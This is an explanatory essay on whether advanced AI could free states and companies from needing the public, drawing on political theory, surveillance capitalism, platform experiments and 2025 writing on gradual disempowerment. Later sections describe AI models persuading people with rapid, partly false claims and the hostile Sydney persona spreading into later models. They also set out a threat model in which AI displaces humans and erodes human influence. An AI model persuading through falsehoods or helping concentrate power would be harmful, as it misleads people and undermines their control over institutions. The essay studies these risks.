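# From modifying users' behavior to not needing users: whether AI frees the powerful from depending on the public

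## What the powerful need from people, and when that need restrains them

People in power depend on other people. A king needs soldiers and taxes, an employer needs labor, and a newspaper needs readers. Political writers have argued for centuries that these needs restrain the powerful, because people can stop meeting them. Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for an economic order that takes human experience as raw material for predicting and steering behavior. Its recent critics describe companies that gain power by watching their users and so need those users to keep taking part. Recent writers on artificial intelligence and concentrated power, by contrast, describe systems that do the work themselves, so that whoever controls them may need few people's cooperation.

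A social network funded by advertising is an example of the older arrangement, in which a powerful company still needs people. Its users pay nothing. The company records what they look at and for how long, uses the records to predict what will influence them, and sells advertisers the chance to do so. If the users left for good, the company would have nothing to record and nobody to influence, and the advertisers would stop paying.

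A company that sells engineering designs to a dozen other firms could hand nearly all of its work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a series of actions with software tools toward a goal, with little human direction. The agents would draft the designs, test them in simulation, bill the clients and answer complaints. The company would have no reason to steer the public, and its owner might not notice if a million people refused to deal with it. Some writers expect advanced AI, a hypothetical AI able to replace people in most economic, administrative and military work, to make companies and governments generally as independent of the public as this owner.

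The social network's influence over its users has the same source as its need for them, and that need may give the users some influence in return. The owner of the design company neither has that influence over the public nor needs the public.

### Six roles

Even the design company needs clients to pay it, and police and courts to protect its property. Asking only whether a powerful actor needs people is therefore too coarse. It helps to separate the roles in which the actor can need them, because withdrawal, meaning that people stop supplying what the actor needs, takes a different form in each.

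| Role | What people supply | What withdrawal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Labor and skill | Striking, quitting, working slowly |
| Customer | Money for goods and services | Buying elsewhere or going without |
| Source of data | Records of behavior, writing, images | Leaving a service, refusing collection |
| Audience to be influenced | Attention, and then purchases or votes | Ignoring the message, switching off |
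| Taxpayer | Revenue for the state | Evading tax, moving money abroad |
| Soldier or official | Enforcement and administration | Deserting, refusing orders |

People can lose one role and keep the others. A supermarket that replaces its cashiers with machines needs fewer workers but just as many shoppers. A state with large oil revenues can manage with few taxpayers and still need an army. Users of a free social network neither work for the company nor pay it, but they give it data and an audience for advertisements. A company with all the data it can use still needs that audience. Zuboff's 2015 claim that data companies no longer need the population as employees or customers concerns only two of the six roles.

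The roles affect one another over time. A worker who loses her wages buys less and pays less tax, so her former employer's savings can later reduce another firm's sales.

It also matters who needs whom. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) complained that his colleagues treated power as something a person has, and ranked the members of a community by how much they had. He argued that saying someone has power is empty until one adds over whom. The same is true of dependence, since a government can be unable to survive a month without its army officers but able to ignore its farm laborers.

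### Rule as cooperation

The idea that rule rests on cooperation dates back to at least the 1550s. In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, an essay he wrote as a student at Orléans, La Boétie asked why so many cities and nations put up with a single tyrant who has only the power they give him. He argued that the tyrant has two eyes and two hands, like anyone else. His subjects supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them, he lives off their harvests and revenues, and their children fight his wars. His subjects therefore don't need to attack him. "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," La Boétie wrote, and he compared the abandoned tyrant to a colossus that falls under its own weight once its pedestal is gone.

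Later in the essay, La Boétie describes a hierarchy of people who profit from tyranny. Five or six have the tyrant's ear and share in his plunder. Six hundred profit under the six, and six thousand under the six hundred, with provinces to govern and finances to manage. Further down, a hundred thousand and even millions are tied to the tyrant through those above them. This complicates his advice, since by his own estimate almost as many people come to find tyranny advantageous as would prefer liberty. It also shows more exactly whom the tyrant needs. He loses some grain if a peasant refuses to serve, but his favorites can kill him, and La Boétie observed that most of the dictators of former days died at the hands of the people closest to them.

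Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume reached a similar view. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, he argued that the governed always have force on their side because they outnumber their governors, so governors have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant the belief that the government is useful and the belief that its rulers have a right to power and its subjects a right to their property. He treated fear as secondary, since a tyrant's own bodily strength does not reach far and people fear him because they expect others to obey him.

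Hume qualified the maxim. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his harmless subjects "like brute beasts," against their inclination, but he had to lead his mamluks or praetorian guards, the soldiers on whom his rule rested, by their opinion. The maxim therefore covers despotism only because a despot needs people to hold the weapons. An emperor can depend entirely on a few thousand armed men and feel no restraint from the millions those men keep down.

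Arendt (1969), in *Reflections on Violence*, an essay she later expanded into the book *On Violence*, rebuilt the argument on a distinction between power and violence. Power, for her, arises when people act together, so it always requires many people. Violence relies on weapons and other implements, and up to a point it doesn't require many people. She argued that governments have always had far better weapons than their subjects, but that this advantage lasts only as long as soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian Revolution, for example, the weapons changed hands within hours.

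Arendt's account of France in 1968 shows how such a need can force a ruler to bargain. During the student revolt, President de Gaulle traveled by night to see his generals. In Arendt's reading, commands would not have been enough, so he sought their support by making concessions, including an amnesty for General Salan, an old enemy. She admitted that little was known about the negotiations. If she was right, the army won these concessions because it could have stood aside, and the general public had no part in the bargain.

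Arendt thought that withdrawing support from a ruler could fail. In her view violence can destroy power, though it cannot create it, and she expected that a campaign like Gandhi's against Stalin's Russia or Hitler's Germany would have ended in massacre and submission. But she denied that any government had ever lived on violence alone, since even a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. The one exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would eliminate the human factor and might permit one man with a pushbutton to destroy whomever he pleased. She took the idea from M. W. Thring, a British engineer who had forecast in 1968 that robots would make human soldiers "completely obsolete" within a very few years. Thring's timing was badly wrong, but Arendt's claim is about what would happen if such robots existed, so it does not depend on when they arrive.

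The scope of this exception is open to dispute. Champlin (2011), in *The Weakening of Power Through Violence*, describes Arendt's machines as "perfectly obedient," and the exception depends heavily on that obedience. A robot army that outside engineers could switch off would leave its commander dependent on the engineers. Roger Berkowitz, writing about drones in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), concedes that somebody must build, program and maintain such machines, so no tyrant is fully autonomous. He doubts that this protects anyone much, because a programmer or an electrician can justify his job far more easily than a soldier who has to arrest and kill dissenters. On this view, automation leaves the ruler dependent on fewer people, who are farther from the harm. These specialists do seem less willing to refuse, but their refusal could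 do more damage, since a ruler may find a rare specialist harder to replace than a conscript.

### Exit and voice

Discontented people can leave, or they can complain and press for change from within. The usual terms for these options, exit and voice, come from the economist Albert Hirschman. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he at first treated voice as taking time, effort and sometimes money, and exit as generally taking none of these. He later described situations in which taking part is a benefit in itself.

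In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, the political scientists Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) model this as a game between a government and a citizen, or a group of citizens. The government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. She can exit, for example by emigrating or moving her savings, for a payoff of E. She can stay loyal and accept the loss, for a payoff of 0. Or she can use voice, which lowers her payoff by c. The government then either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between exit and loyalty. Whenever she ends up loyal, the government gains L, the value to it of her votes, investment or support.

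The model is solved by working backward. After the government has ignored her, the citizen leaves only if E is greater than 0. If she would stay, the government gets 1 + L by ignoring her and only L by giving in, so it ignores her, however much it values her loyalty. If she would leave, it gets 1 by ignoring her and L by giving in, so it gives in only if L is greater than 1. The citizen therefore needs both a believable threat to leave and a government that values her loyalty enough to give in. Even then, she speaks up only if success, worth 1 − c, is at least as good as leaving. For example, wealthy parents who could force a public school to improve may choose a private one instead.

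Hirschman wrote as if the threat of exit were enough to get a manager's attention. Clark, Golder and Golder point out that this assumes the firm depends on the customers who leave. According to the argument about advanced AI, the powerful would depend less on the public, so L, the value the state places on a citizen's loyalty in the game, would fall. People might keep every freedom to emigrate, boycott or resign, but those in charge would not care if they did.

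In the game, a government also ignores people who cannot leave, whether or not it needs them, so we can infer little about a government's needs from a quiet population. Most observers thought communist East Germany was stable and fairly independent of its citizens until Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989 and gave East Germans a way to leave.

### When a dependence is a check

A dependence is a powerful actor's need for something that other people supply. It becomes a check, meaning that it restrains the actor, only under three conditions. The people's contribution must matter. They must be able to withhold it together and bear the consequences. The actor must have no easy way to replace or force them.

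Pay is a poor guide to how much a contribution matters. The sociologist Frances Fox Piven, in an interview with Global Dialogue, the magazine of the International Sociological Association, gives the example of maids and nannies. If they stop work, the lawyers, accountants and managers who employ them may be unable to go to work, which disrupts their firms too. People at the bottom of a complex system can disrupt it, and Piven regards this as the historical source of their power.

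Withholding the contribution is harder than La Boétie suggested when he wrote as if a people only had to wish for freedom to have it. The first person to refuse, alone, takes the whole punishment, while the tyrant hardly notices the loss. Similarly, a shop with a thousand customers needs them as a group but can do without any one of them. People have this kind of leverage only as a group, and the group has to organize, which is why Arendt thought that terror works only after a regime has broken up every organized opposition and left people isolated.

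Slavery is the clearest case of the powerful depending on people without being restrained by that dependence. Masters depended heavily on their slaves' labor, and the slaves always outnumbered them. Arendt explained the masters' rule by their organized solidarity, and cited Xenophon's remark that citizens of a Greek city acted as one another's bodyguards against the slaves. The masters' need for labor protected hardly any slaves, because the masters could make refusing to work unbearable.

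Emerson gives the clearest account of how replacement affects power. He holds that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, which rises with how much B wants what A controls and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. The weaker party can reduce the imbalance in four ways. It can want less from the stronger party, find another source, make the stronger party value it more (for instance, by giving that party status), or join with others in the same position so that the stronger party has nowhere else to turn. A union that enrolls every qualified worker in a town uses the last method, but a machine that performs the same work defeats it by giving the employer a source of labor that no coalition of workers can close.

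### A limit on leverage

These conditions yield a simple bound. Let leverage be the largest concession that a group can extract by threatening to withdraw. Replacement cost is what the powerful actor would have to spend to obtain by other means what the group now supplies. Then

leverage ≤ the smaller of (loss from withdrawal, replacement cost).

An actor will refuse people's demands when losing what they provide, or paying to replace it, is less of a burden than meeting those demands.

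In an invented example, a group's refusal to work would cost its employer $100 million, and replacing the group would cost $80 million. The group can extract at most $80 million, because an employer facing a demand for $90 million would save $10 million by replacing everyone. If new software cuts the replacement cost to $5 million, the most the group can extract also falls to $5 million. The group loses almost 94 percent of its maximum leverage, even though its work is worth as much as before and a refusal would still cost $100 million if the employer could not replace the group.

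Cheaper replacement does not always lower the limit. Had the cost fallen from $200 million to $120 million, the limit would have stayed at $100 million, because replacing the group would still have cost the employer more than waiting out the refusal. Automation can therefore advance for years without reducing a group's leverage, then reduce it quickly once replacement costs less than the loss from a refusal.

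The cost of replacing workers includes more than the price of the machine. It also includes the output lost during the changeover, the new system's mistakes and the demands its supplier may make later, because an employer who replaces a workforce with another company's AI becomes dependent on that company. The cost of using force also limits what workers can win. If the employer could have the strikers driven back to work for $2 million, they could hope to win at most $2 million.

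Actual leverage can fall well below the limit because strikers may run out of savings, quarrel among themselves or fail to convince the employer that they are serious. The limit also doesn't cover concessions the powerful make for reasons other than a threat, such as law or conviction.

Soldiers are the extreme case because a ruler whose army refuses to fight may lose everything. The army's leverage is therefore limited almost entirely by how easily the ruler can replace or coerce it. A cheap, obedient substitute would take more leverage from soldiers than from anyone else.

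## Surveillance capitalism: power that works through users

In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015), an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, argued that Google, one of the world's most valuable companies, had little need of most people as workers or paying customers. She argued that it still badly needed records of what people did, and needed to be able to reach them so that its clients could influence what they did next.

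### From a search to a sale

In its first years, Google logged users' searches and clicks and used the logs to improve the search engine for them. After the dot-com crash, investors wanted revenue, and Google's leaders, who had disliked advertising, began using the logs to predict which advertisements each user would click. In *'The goal is to automate us'* (Naughton, 2019), an interview for the Observer, Zuboff said that surveillance capitalism began with this decision around 2001. She said Google's revenue had grown by 3,590 percent by the time it sold shares to the public in 2004.

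She calls the raw material of these predictions behavioral surplus, meaning data about users beyond what a company needs to improve the service they use. A simplified auction shows why it is worth money. Google usually charges an advertiser only when somebody clicks, so the amount it can expect from showing an advertisement once is

expected revenue = price per click × probability of a click.

Suppose a shoe shop offers $1.00 per click and a running club offers $0.60. If Google knew nothing about the user, it would show the shop's advertisement. But its records may suggest that this user has a 1 percent chance of clicking on the shop's advertisement and a 3 percent chance of clicking on the club's. Each showing is then worth 1 cent for the shop's advertisement and 1.8 cents for the club's, so Google expects to earn 80 percent more by choosing the club.

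A company can also earn more by raising the probability itself. Zuboff argues that competition pushes companies to do this. They first gathered more data, then more varied data from phones, cars and homes, and eventually learned that the surest way to predict behavior is to shape it. One of her examples is Pokémon Go, a phone game from a company that started inside Google, which steered players toward restaurants and shops that had paid for the visits. A data scientist told her that people in the field were learning to write the music that would make users dance. In her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, she named the result instrumentarian power, which shapes behavior through digital devices rather than by force. Unlike a totalitarian party, which wants to control people's beliefs, the companies in her account don't care what people believe as long as they click, drive or buy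 as predicted.

All of this stops if people stop taking part. They have to keep using the service because old records become outdated. Somebody who bought a refrigerator last month, for example, no longer wants one. They have to see the advertisement or nudge when it arrives. They also need money to spend or a vote to cast, or nobody would pay to influence them. Only the steps in between happen without them, when Google's computers make the predictions and other businesses buy the results.

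However, people can take part without consenting. Google's Street View cars photographed houses without asking, and some also collected data from private Wi-Fi networks, for which the company paid $7 million in a settlement with American states. Zuboff describes this as a general method in which a company enters undefended territory, continues until somebody resists, then pays fines that are small compared with the return. Because people cannot withhold data they don't know they are supplying, their place in the process gives them less leverage than it seems to.

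### Detroit and Silicon Valley

Zuboff contrasts Google with the industrial corporation, which drew its workers and buyers from the population around it. Her example is the five-dollar day, the wage Henry Ford introduced in 1914. In her reading, Ford had realized that mass production depends on a public able to buy the products, so he had to value the worker and the consumer as one person. She grants that the old corporations had many failings and did violent things, but argues that because companies and the public needed each other, the arrangement led over time to durable jobs, career ladders, rising wages and affordable goods.

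Ford is a better example of needing workers than of needing customers. *Did Henry Ford Pay Efficiency Wages?* (1987), by the economists Daniel Raff and Lawrence Summers, reported that turnover at his company had reached 370 percent in 1913, so he had to fill the average job several times that year. After the raise, applicants queued for jobs and productivity rose. Ford's roughly 14,000 workers could have bought only a small share of the cars he made, but they had been quitting one by one, and replacing them was expensive.

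Zuboff borrowed a comparison from the consultants James Manyika and Michael Chui to show how much had changed. The last row of the table gives revenue per employee.

| | Three largest Detroit carmakers, 1990 | Three largest Silicon Valley companies, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $250 billion | $247 billion |
| Employees | 1.2 million | 137,000 |
| Market value | $36 billion | $1.09 trillion |
| Revenue per employee | about $208,000 | about $1.8 million |

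Prices rose by about 80 percent between the two dates. Adjusted for inflation, the gap in revenue per employee falls from nearly ninefold to about fivefold, which is still large. Google had about 48,000 employees and, Zuboff says, thousands of applicants for every opening, whereas General Motors was the world's largest private employer in 1953.

The figures give much less information about customers. Zuboff doesn't name the three Silicon Valley companies, but Apple was by far the largest in 2014. Its revenue of more than $180 billion came mainly from selling phones, computers and other devices, many of them to the same public that Detroit had served. Apple also left most of the assembly to contractors such as Foxconn, whose workers weren't on Silicon Valley payrolls. So part of the fall in employees reflects outsourcing.

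The claim about customers rests on Google's revenue, which comes from advertisers and other businesses that buy its data analyses, not from users. Zuboff calls the absence of both ties the "structural independence of the firm from its populations." The population still supplies the data and is the target of whatever the data helps to sell. She describes Google as formally indifferent to its users, meaning that it doesn't mind what they say or do as long as they do it where Google can record it. But the company still needed people to go online.

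Zuboff drew on *Why Nations Fail*, the 2012 book by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, to explain why this independence mattered for democracy. They argued that elites in nineteenth-century Britain had reason to accept popular demands for political reform, because crushing those demands would have damaged an economy on which the elites' own fortunes depended. Zuboff responded that "Google bears no such risks." A company that neither employs the public nor sells to it loses little when the public is poor or has no political voice.

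This step has a gap, because Google still depends indirectly on the public's wages. Most of its advertisers sell to households, and they would not pay to reach people too poor to buy anything. Other firms also still employed most people in 2014. Google had become independent of the public as workers and direct customers, but business owners in general had not, and Acemoglu and Robinson were writing about elites as a whole. Their argument would fail on the scale Zuboff feared only if most companies came to resemble Google and their clients also stopped selling to the public. Still, Zuboff did identify a loss of dependence that happened without advanced AI, through software that let a small staff serve a billion people and a way to charge someone else for it.

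### From missing ties to dependent users

The 2019 book extends the comparison. General Motors employed 735,000 people in 1965, when its market value peaked at $225 billion. Google was worth $532 billion at the end of 2016 and had never employed more than 75,000. The contrast has since narrowed a little, as Google's parent company had more than 180,000 employees by the end of 2024. Zuboff also added a case about consumers, drawing on the historian T. H. Breen. She argued that American colonists came to see buying British goods as a partnership with Britain, and that refusing to buy them helped unite the colonists before the revolution.

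The book's larger addition is its account of users' dependence. Workers and employers had needed each other, but Zuboff now saw people who needed the services far more than the companies needed any one of them. People find work, talk to their families, do their schoolwork and manage their health care through the same channels that collect their data. She told Naughton that most people find it difficult to withdraw and many wonder whether it is even possible. This fits Emerson's account of power well, because a single user has few alternatives while the company has a billion other users. Nearly all the power therefore lies with the company unless users act together.

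Zuboff (2022), in *Surveillance Capitalism or Democracy?*, argues that governments have also come to depend on these companies. She divides the history into four stages, each of which makes the next possible. Companies turn human behavior into a commodity, concentrate the ability to compute with the data, use it to steer people from a distance, and finally dominate whole systems that states rely on. Her example of the last stage is the pandemic, when governments fighting the virus had to contend with Apple's and Google's control of the world's phones. She argues that democratic states are the only rival able to abolish the underlying business, because they can make and enforce law. She had come to place her hope in legislation, and saw almost no role for users who leave.

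### How far behavior moved

Zuboff's account of power over users depends on whether companies can change what people do. Facebook provided the best-known early evidence. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment that altered what 689,003 users saw for one week in January 2012. Facebook hid some of their friends' posts containing positive words from one group of users, and some containing negative words from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. For comparison groups, Facebook hid posts at random. The researchers then counted emotional words in the users' own posts.

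People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words, but the difference was about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. Reducing negative posts had an effect of similar size in the other direction. Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions had spread without people's awareness, and pointed out that even tiny effects add up across so many users. But they measured word choice, and someone may match the tone of a page without feeling any different. PNAS, which published the study, later attached an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, which said that people had questioned whether users had given informed consent or had a chance to opt out. The dispute over consent made the experiment famous, and probably made the effect seem larger than it was.

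Voting is a harder test, because it happens away from the screen and leaves an official record. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million American adults a message encouraging them to vote, with a link to polling places, a button for reporting that they had voted, and photos of friends who had already pressed it. About 611,000 others saw the message without the photos, and 613,000 saw no message. In *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012) checked a sample of users against public voting records. Those who saw the photos were 0.39 percent more likely to vote than those who saw no message, while the message without photos made no difference.

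The researchers estimated that the message produced 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through the friends of people who saw it, according to UC San Diego, where several of them worked. The direct figure looks conservative, since 0.39 percent of 60 million would be about 234,000. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting, although people were already receiving many appeals to vote from campaigns.

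An increase of that size can matter if a company distributes it unevenly. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain warned in 2014 that Facebook could show such a message only to users it expected to favor one candidate, without anyone outside the company finding out. A margin of 537 votes in Florida decided the 2000 presidential election. In a race that close, a company with a weak influence over very many people could change the result by getting more of one candidate's supporters to vote, without changing anyone's opinion.

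Changing opinions has proved much harder. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on experiments with users who had agreed to take part. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the usual ranked feed with a chronological one for three months, using samples of more than 20,000 people on each platform. People spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut about 23,000 Facebook users' exposure to politically like-minded sources by roughly a third and also found no measurable effect on attitudes.

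For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users and paid a random subset to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. The effects on turnout and polarization were close to zero. Leaving Facebook may have slightly lowered support for Donald Trump, but the estimate did not meet the researchers' preregistered significance threshold. In a companion experiment, they removed political advertisements from the feeds of tens of thousands of users and found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

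These experiments lasted only weeks or months, in a country where most voters had already made up their minds. Each changed what a tiny fraction of users saw while their friends, newspapers and politicians carried on as before, so none could measure the effect of fifteen years of social media on everybody at once. Meta had also taken emergency measures against misinformation during part of the period, which may have made its ordinary ranking seem less harmful than it usually is. Even so, if the platforms could reliably redirect people's political views, the experiments should have detected some effect.

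Zuboff's theory is mainly about commerce, and the evidence there is also mixed. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran experiments in which eBay stopped buying search advertisements. When eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name, almost all of the visitors who would have clicked those advertisements came through the ordinary search results instead. Its other search advertisements brought in some new and occasional buyers, but most of the spending went on reaching regular customers who would have bought anyway. An accurate prediction that somebody will buy is easy to mistake for influence over that person. The advertiser pays in either case, so a company can make a lot of money from predictions without influencing buyers much.

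The platforms clearly did affect attention. In the chronological-feed experiment, changing the ranking changed how long people stayed, and Meta sells that time to advertisers. The findings are consistent with Meta being good at keeping people in front of advertisements, fairly good at guessing what they want, and much worse at changing their minds.

### Monopoly, or capitalism as usual

The novelist and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow offers a rival explanation based on this kind of doubt in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020), arguing that Zuboff takes the industry's sales talk too seriously. Companies that sell advertising have a strong incentive to exaggerate their power over customers. Much of what looks like persuasion, he says, is finding people who already want something, such as the few shopping for a refrigerator this week. Some of it is deception, and some comes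 from controlling the page where people look for answers. Psychological tricks sometimes work, but people get used to them.

Doctorow argues that the power comes from monopoly. A dominant company can collect data even on people who dislike it, because they have nowhere else to go, and it can use its profits to buy rivals and resist regulation. He wants governments to break up the largest firms and force them to let competing services connect to theirs, so that a user could leave Facebook and still talk to friends who stay. In the game that Clark, Golder and Golder describe, this would raise E, the value of leaving. A company that valued its users would then have to take their complaints more seriously.

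Zuboff had already replied in part, telling Naughton that there may be good reasons to break up the largest firms, but that doing so would only produce smaller surveillance capitalists and make room for more of them. In 2022 she added that people who look only at market concentration miss the governing power that companies acquire along with their data. She could also say that Doctorow sets the bar too high when he speaks of mind control, which the voting experiment did not require.

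The experiments favor Doctorow on how strong persuasion is. It is less clear who is right about remedies, because competing firms might track users less to attract them or track them more to attract advertisers. Both writers think the companies' position depends on people using their services. Doctorow thinks people stay because they are blocked from leaving, which suggests that a law could make leaving possible again. Zuboff thinks ordinary life now runs through the services, so the surveillance might continue even if people could choose among several of them.

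The technology critic Evgeny Morozov made a different complaint in *Capitalism's New Clothes* (2019), a long review of Zuboff's book. He argued that her explanation is circular, since companies watch people because surveillance capitalism requires it, and we know it does because companies watch people. He preferred to start with ordinary capitalist motives. Firms want profits and protection from competitors, and they gather data when that helps. He also thought that her contrast with the age of Ford made the older capitalism look better than it was, since its concessions owed much to struggle.

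Zuboff can answer that a general desire for profit doesn't explain why Google's revenue took off when it did, or why so many other firms copied the method. She also ended her 2015 article by asking whether surveillance capitalism would prevail or turn out to be an evolutionary dead end. But if Morozov is right that companies watch and steer people only because it is profitable, then they need people as data sources and audiences only for as long as it stays profitable. A firm that found a more profitable business could lose interest in users' behavior without giving up any of its wealth or power.

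### AI as a persuader

Besides causing such a loss of interest, AI could make the platforms' old method work better. In the experiments of the 2010s, Facebook could hide a post, reorder a feed or display a button, but it could not argue with users as large language models can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models persuade compared with skilled people.

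In three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a stranger for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the stranger was a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. Randomly chosen laypeople moved their partners by 4.7 points more than this neutral chat did, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved their partners by about 13. The debaters had picked the issues themselves, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. After further coaching, including practice against the AI that had beaten them, they moved their partners by 9.7 points.

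The AI's advantage seems to come from speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from 37. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

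In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026. Among those who answered the policy questions a second time, typically ten months after their conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new gift. The participants had volunteered for paid research and sat through a long conversation, which few people would do for a political campaign. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would make the effect last. A company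 that puts advertising into an AI assistant would have regular conversations with its users and a financial reason to try.

An effect of 13 points is hard to compare with one of 0.02 standard deviations on a different measure, but conversation looks like a much stronger way to influence people than reordering their feeds. It may also need less surveillance. If persuasion depends mostly on how many claims someone hears, a persuader can be effective with little data on that person's past behavior. People could then matter less as sources of data but still matter as much as an audience.

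The same change reduces the need for workers. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that well-funded companies, campaigns and states could use AI to replace the professional persuaders they employ for text-based campaigns. A canvasser can refuse to deliver a message they find dishonest, and a campaign that needs ten thousand canvassers has to consider what they will agree to say. With AI, the campaign would depend instead on the company that supplies the model, which could decide which positions it can be used to argue for. The campaign would still need listeners who will stay in the conversation and who have votes or money to give.

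## The argument that advanced AI makes most people unnecessary to the powerful

Persuasion by AI still depends on people who will listen and who have votes or money. But in 2025, three groups of writers argued that advanced AI could leave the powerful needing almost nothing from most people. All three expect AI to do most work better or more cheaply than people can. They disagree about how power would then shift and whether that would require anyone to seek it.

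### Losing influence without a power grab

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask in *Gradual Disempowerment* why economies, states and cultures serve people at all. They call such a system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want, and consider today's systems fairly well aligned, without claiming that they are just. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company, which Kulveit and colleagues call explicit influence. People also have implicit influence, because the systems run on human labor and thought and work badly when people are too sick, ignorant or angry to take part. The researchers suspect that implicit influence matters more, and that we overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Jan Kulveit argues more briefly in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* that civilization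 serves humans mostly because they are extremely useful to it, so we should expect it to serve them less once their thinking stops being useful.

The economy is their clearest case. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces in a year, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of GDP for over a century. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, truck drivers and baristas want her money, and she has money because someone wants her work. If AI did all the work and pay fell to zero, households could keep spending as much only if their income from dividends, rents or government payments rose by an amount equal to roughly 60 percent of GDP, leaving taxes and saving aside. Kulveit and colleagues expect households to lose spending power along with their wages unless governments redistribute income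 on an unprecedented scale.

The two percentages show how much of the economy passes through ordinary people, but they measure those people's leverage poorly. Labor's share of income stayed near 60 percent both when American unions were strong and when they were weak.

This change could happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for every purchase and investment may lose business to rivals whose AI systems decide faster. Training a human expert takes years, but a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, without paying the copy a minimum wage or making social security contributions. Employers and students may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which would speed up the replacement. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues based on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks,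 then collapse before it has taken over all of them, so workers would get little warning from their pay.

Governments need people for taxes, administration and force. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need explains much of what citizens have gained, because governments that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Police officers and soldiers can also refuse orders, and a government that mistreats the population they come from risks losing their loyalty. With advanced AI, a government could draw most of its revenue from companies that run AI systems, use them to administer the law, and detect unrest before it spread. Elections might continue, with politicians signing laws that AI systems had recommended and written, but the government would risk little by ignoring citizens it no longer relied on.

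Kulveit and colleagues argue that an idea, custom or song has survived only if people repeat it, so a belief that ruins the community holding it tends to disappear along with the community. AI systems that write, recommend and eventually read much of a society's culture could remove that limit on harmful ideas. Their early example is Sydney, the volatile and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data for later models, and even models from other companies will slip into similar behavior after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues regard the harm as small. Sydney shows AI helping a cultural pattern spread, but people still had to post the conversations, so the example is far from a culture that can do without people.

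Losses in one area can cause losses in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Household spending recovers, but citizens who used to fund the state now live on its payments, and the state needs them less than before. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another, because people's economic security then depends on the government's continued goodwill. Companies that profit from automation can also spend some of that profit lobbying for more automation.

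People might live comfortably while having less and less influence over the economy, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they would struggle to obtain food, land or energy. At the extreme, politicians and company owners would lose control too, because they would have to follow AI advice they couldn't evaluate or fall behind rivals who followed it.

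### When investing in people stops paying

In *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025) look at the same change from the perspective of the powerful. They argue that states and large companies gain from treating people well because people make them richer, through taxes or profits, and can strengthen or weaken their hold on power, through votes or a believable threat of revolt. Silicon Valley companies gave their engineers stock, free meals and a laundry service because engineers were scarce and competitors would otherwise have hired them.

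An invented example shows how the first reason could lapse. A state spends $150,000 on a child's education and later collects $250,000 more in tax because of it, a gain of $100,000. If AI lowers the value of her skills until the extra tax is only $50,000, the state loses $100,000. Drago and Laine think the powerful will then stop investing in people because it no longer pays, which they call the intelligence curse. They took the name from the resource curse, the tendency of some countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

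People often object that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because we will always want humans to do them. Drago and Laine accept that parents may prefer a human teacher. But they doubt that anyone would pay for one if AI took people's jobs, because states fund schools to produce productive workers and parents pay fees out of wages.

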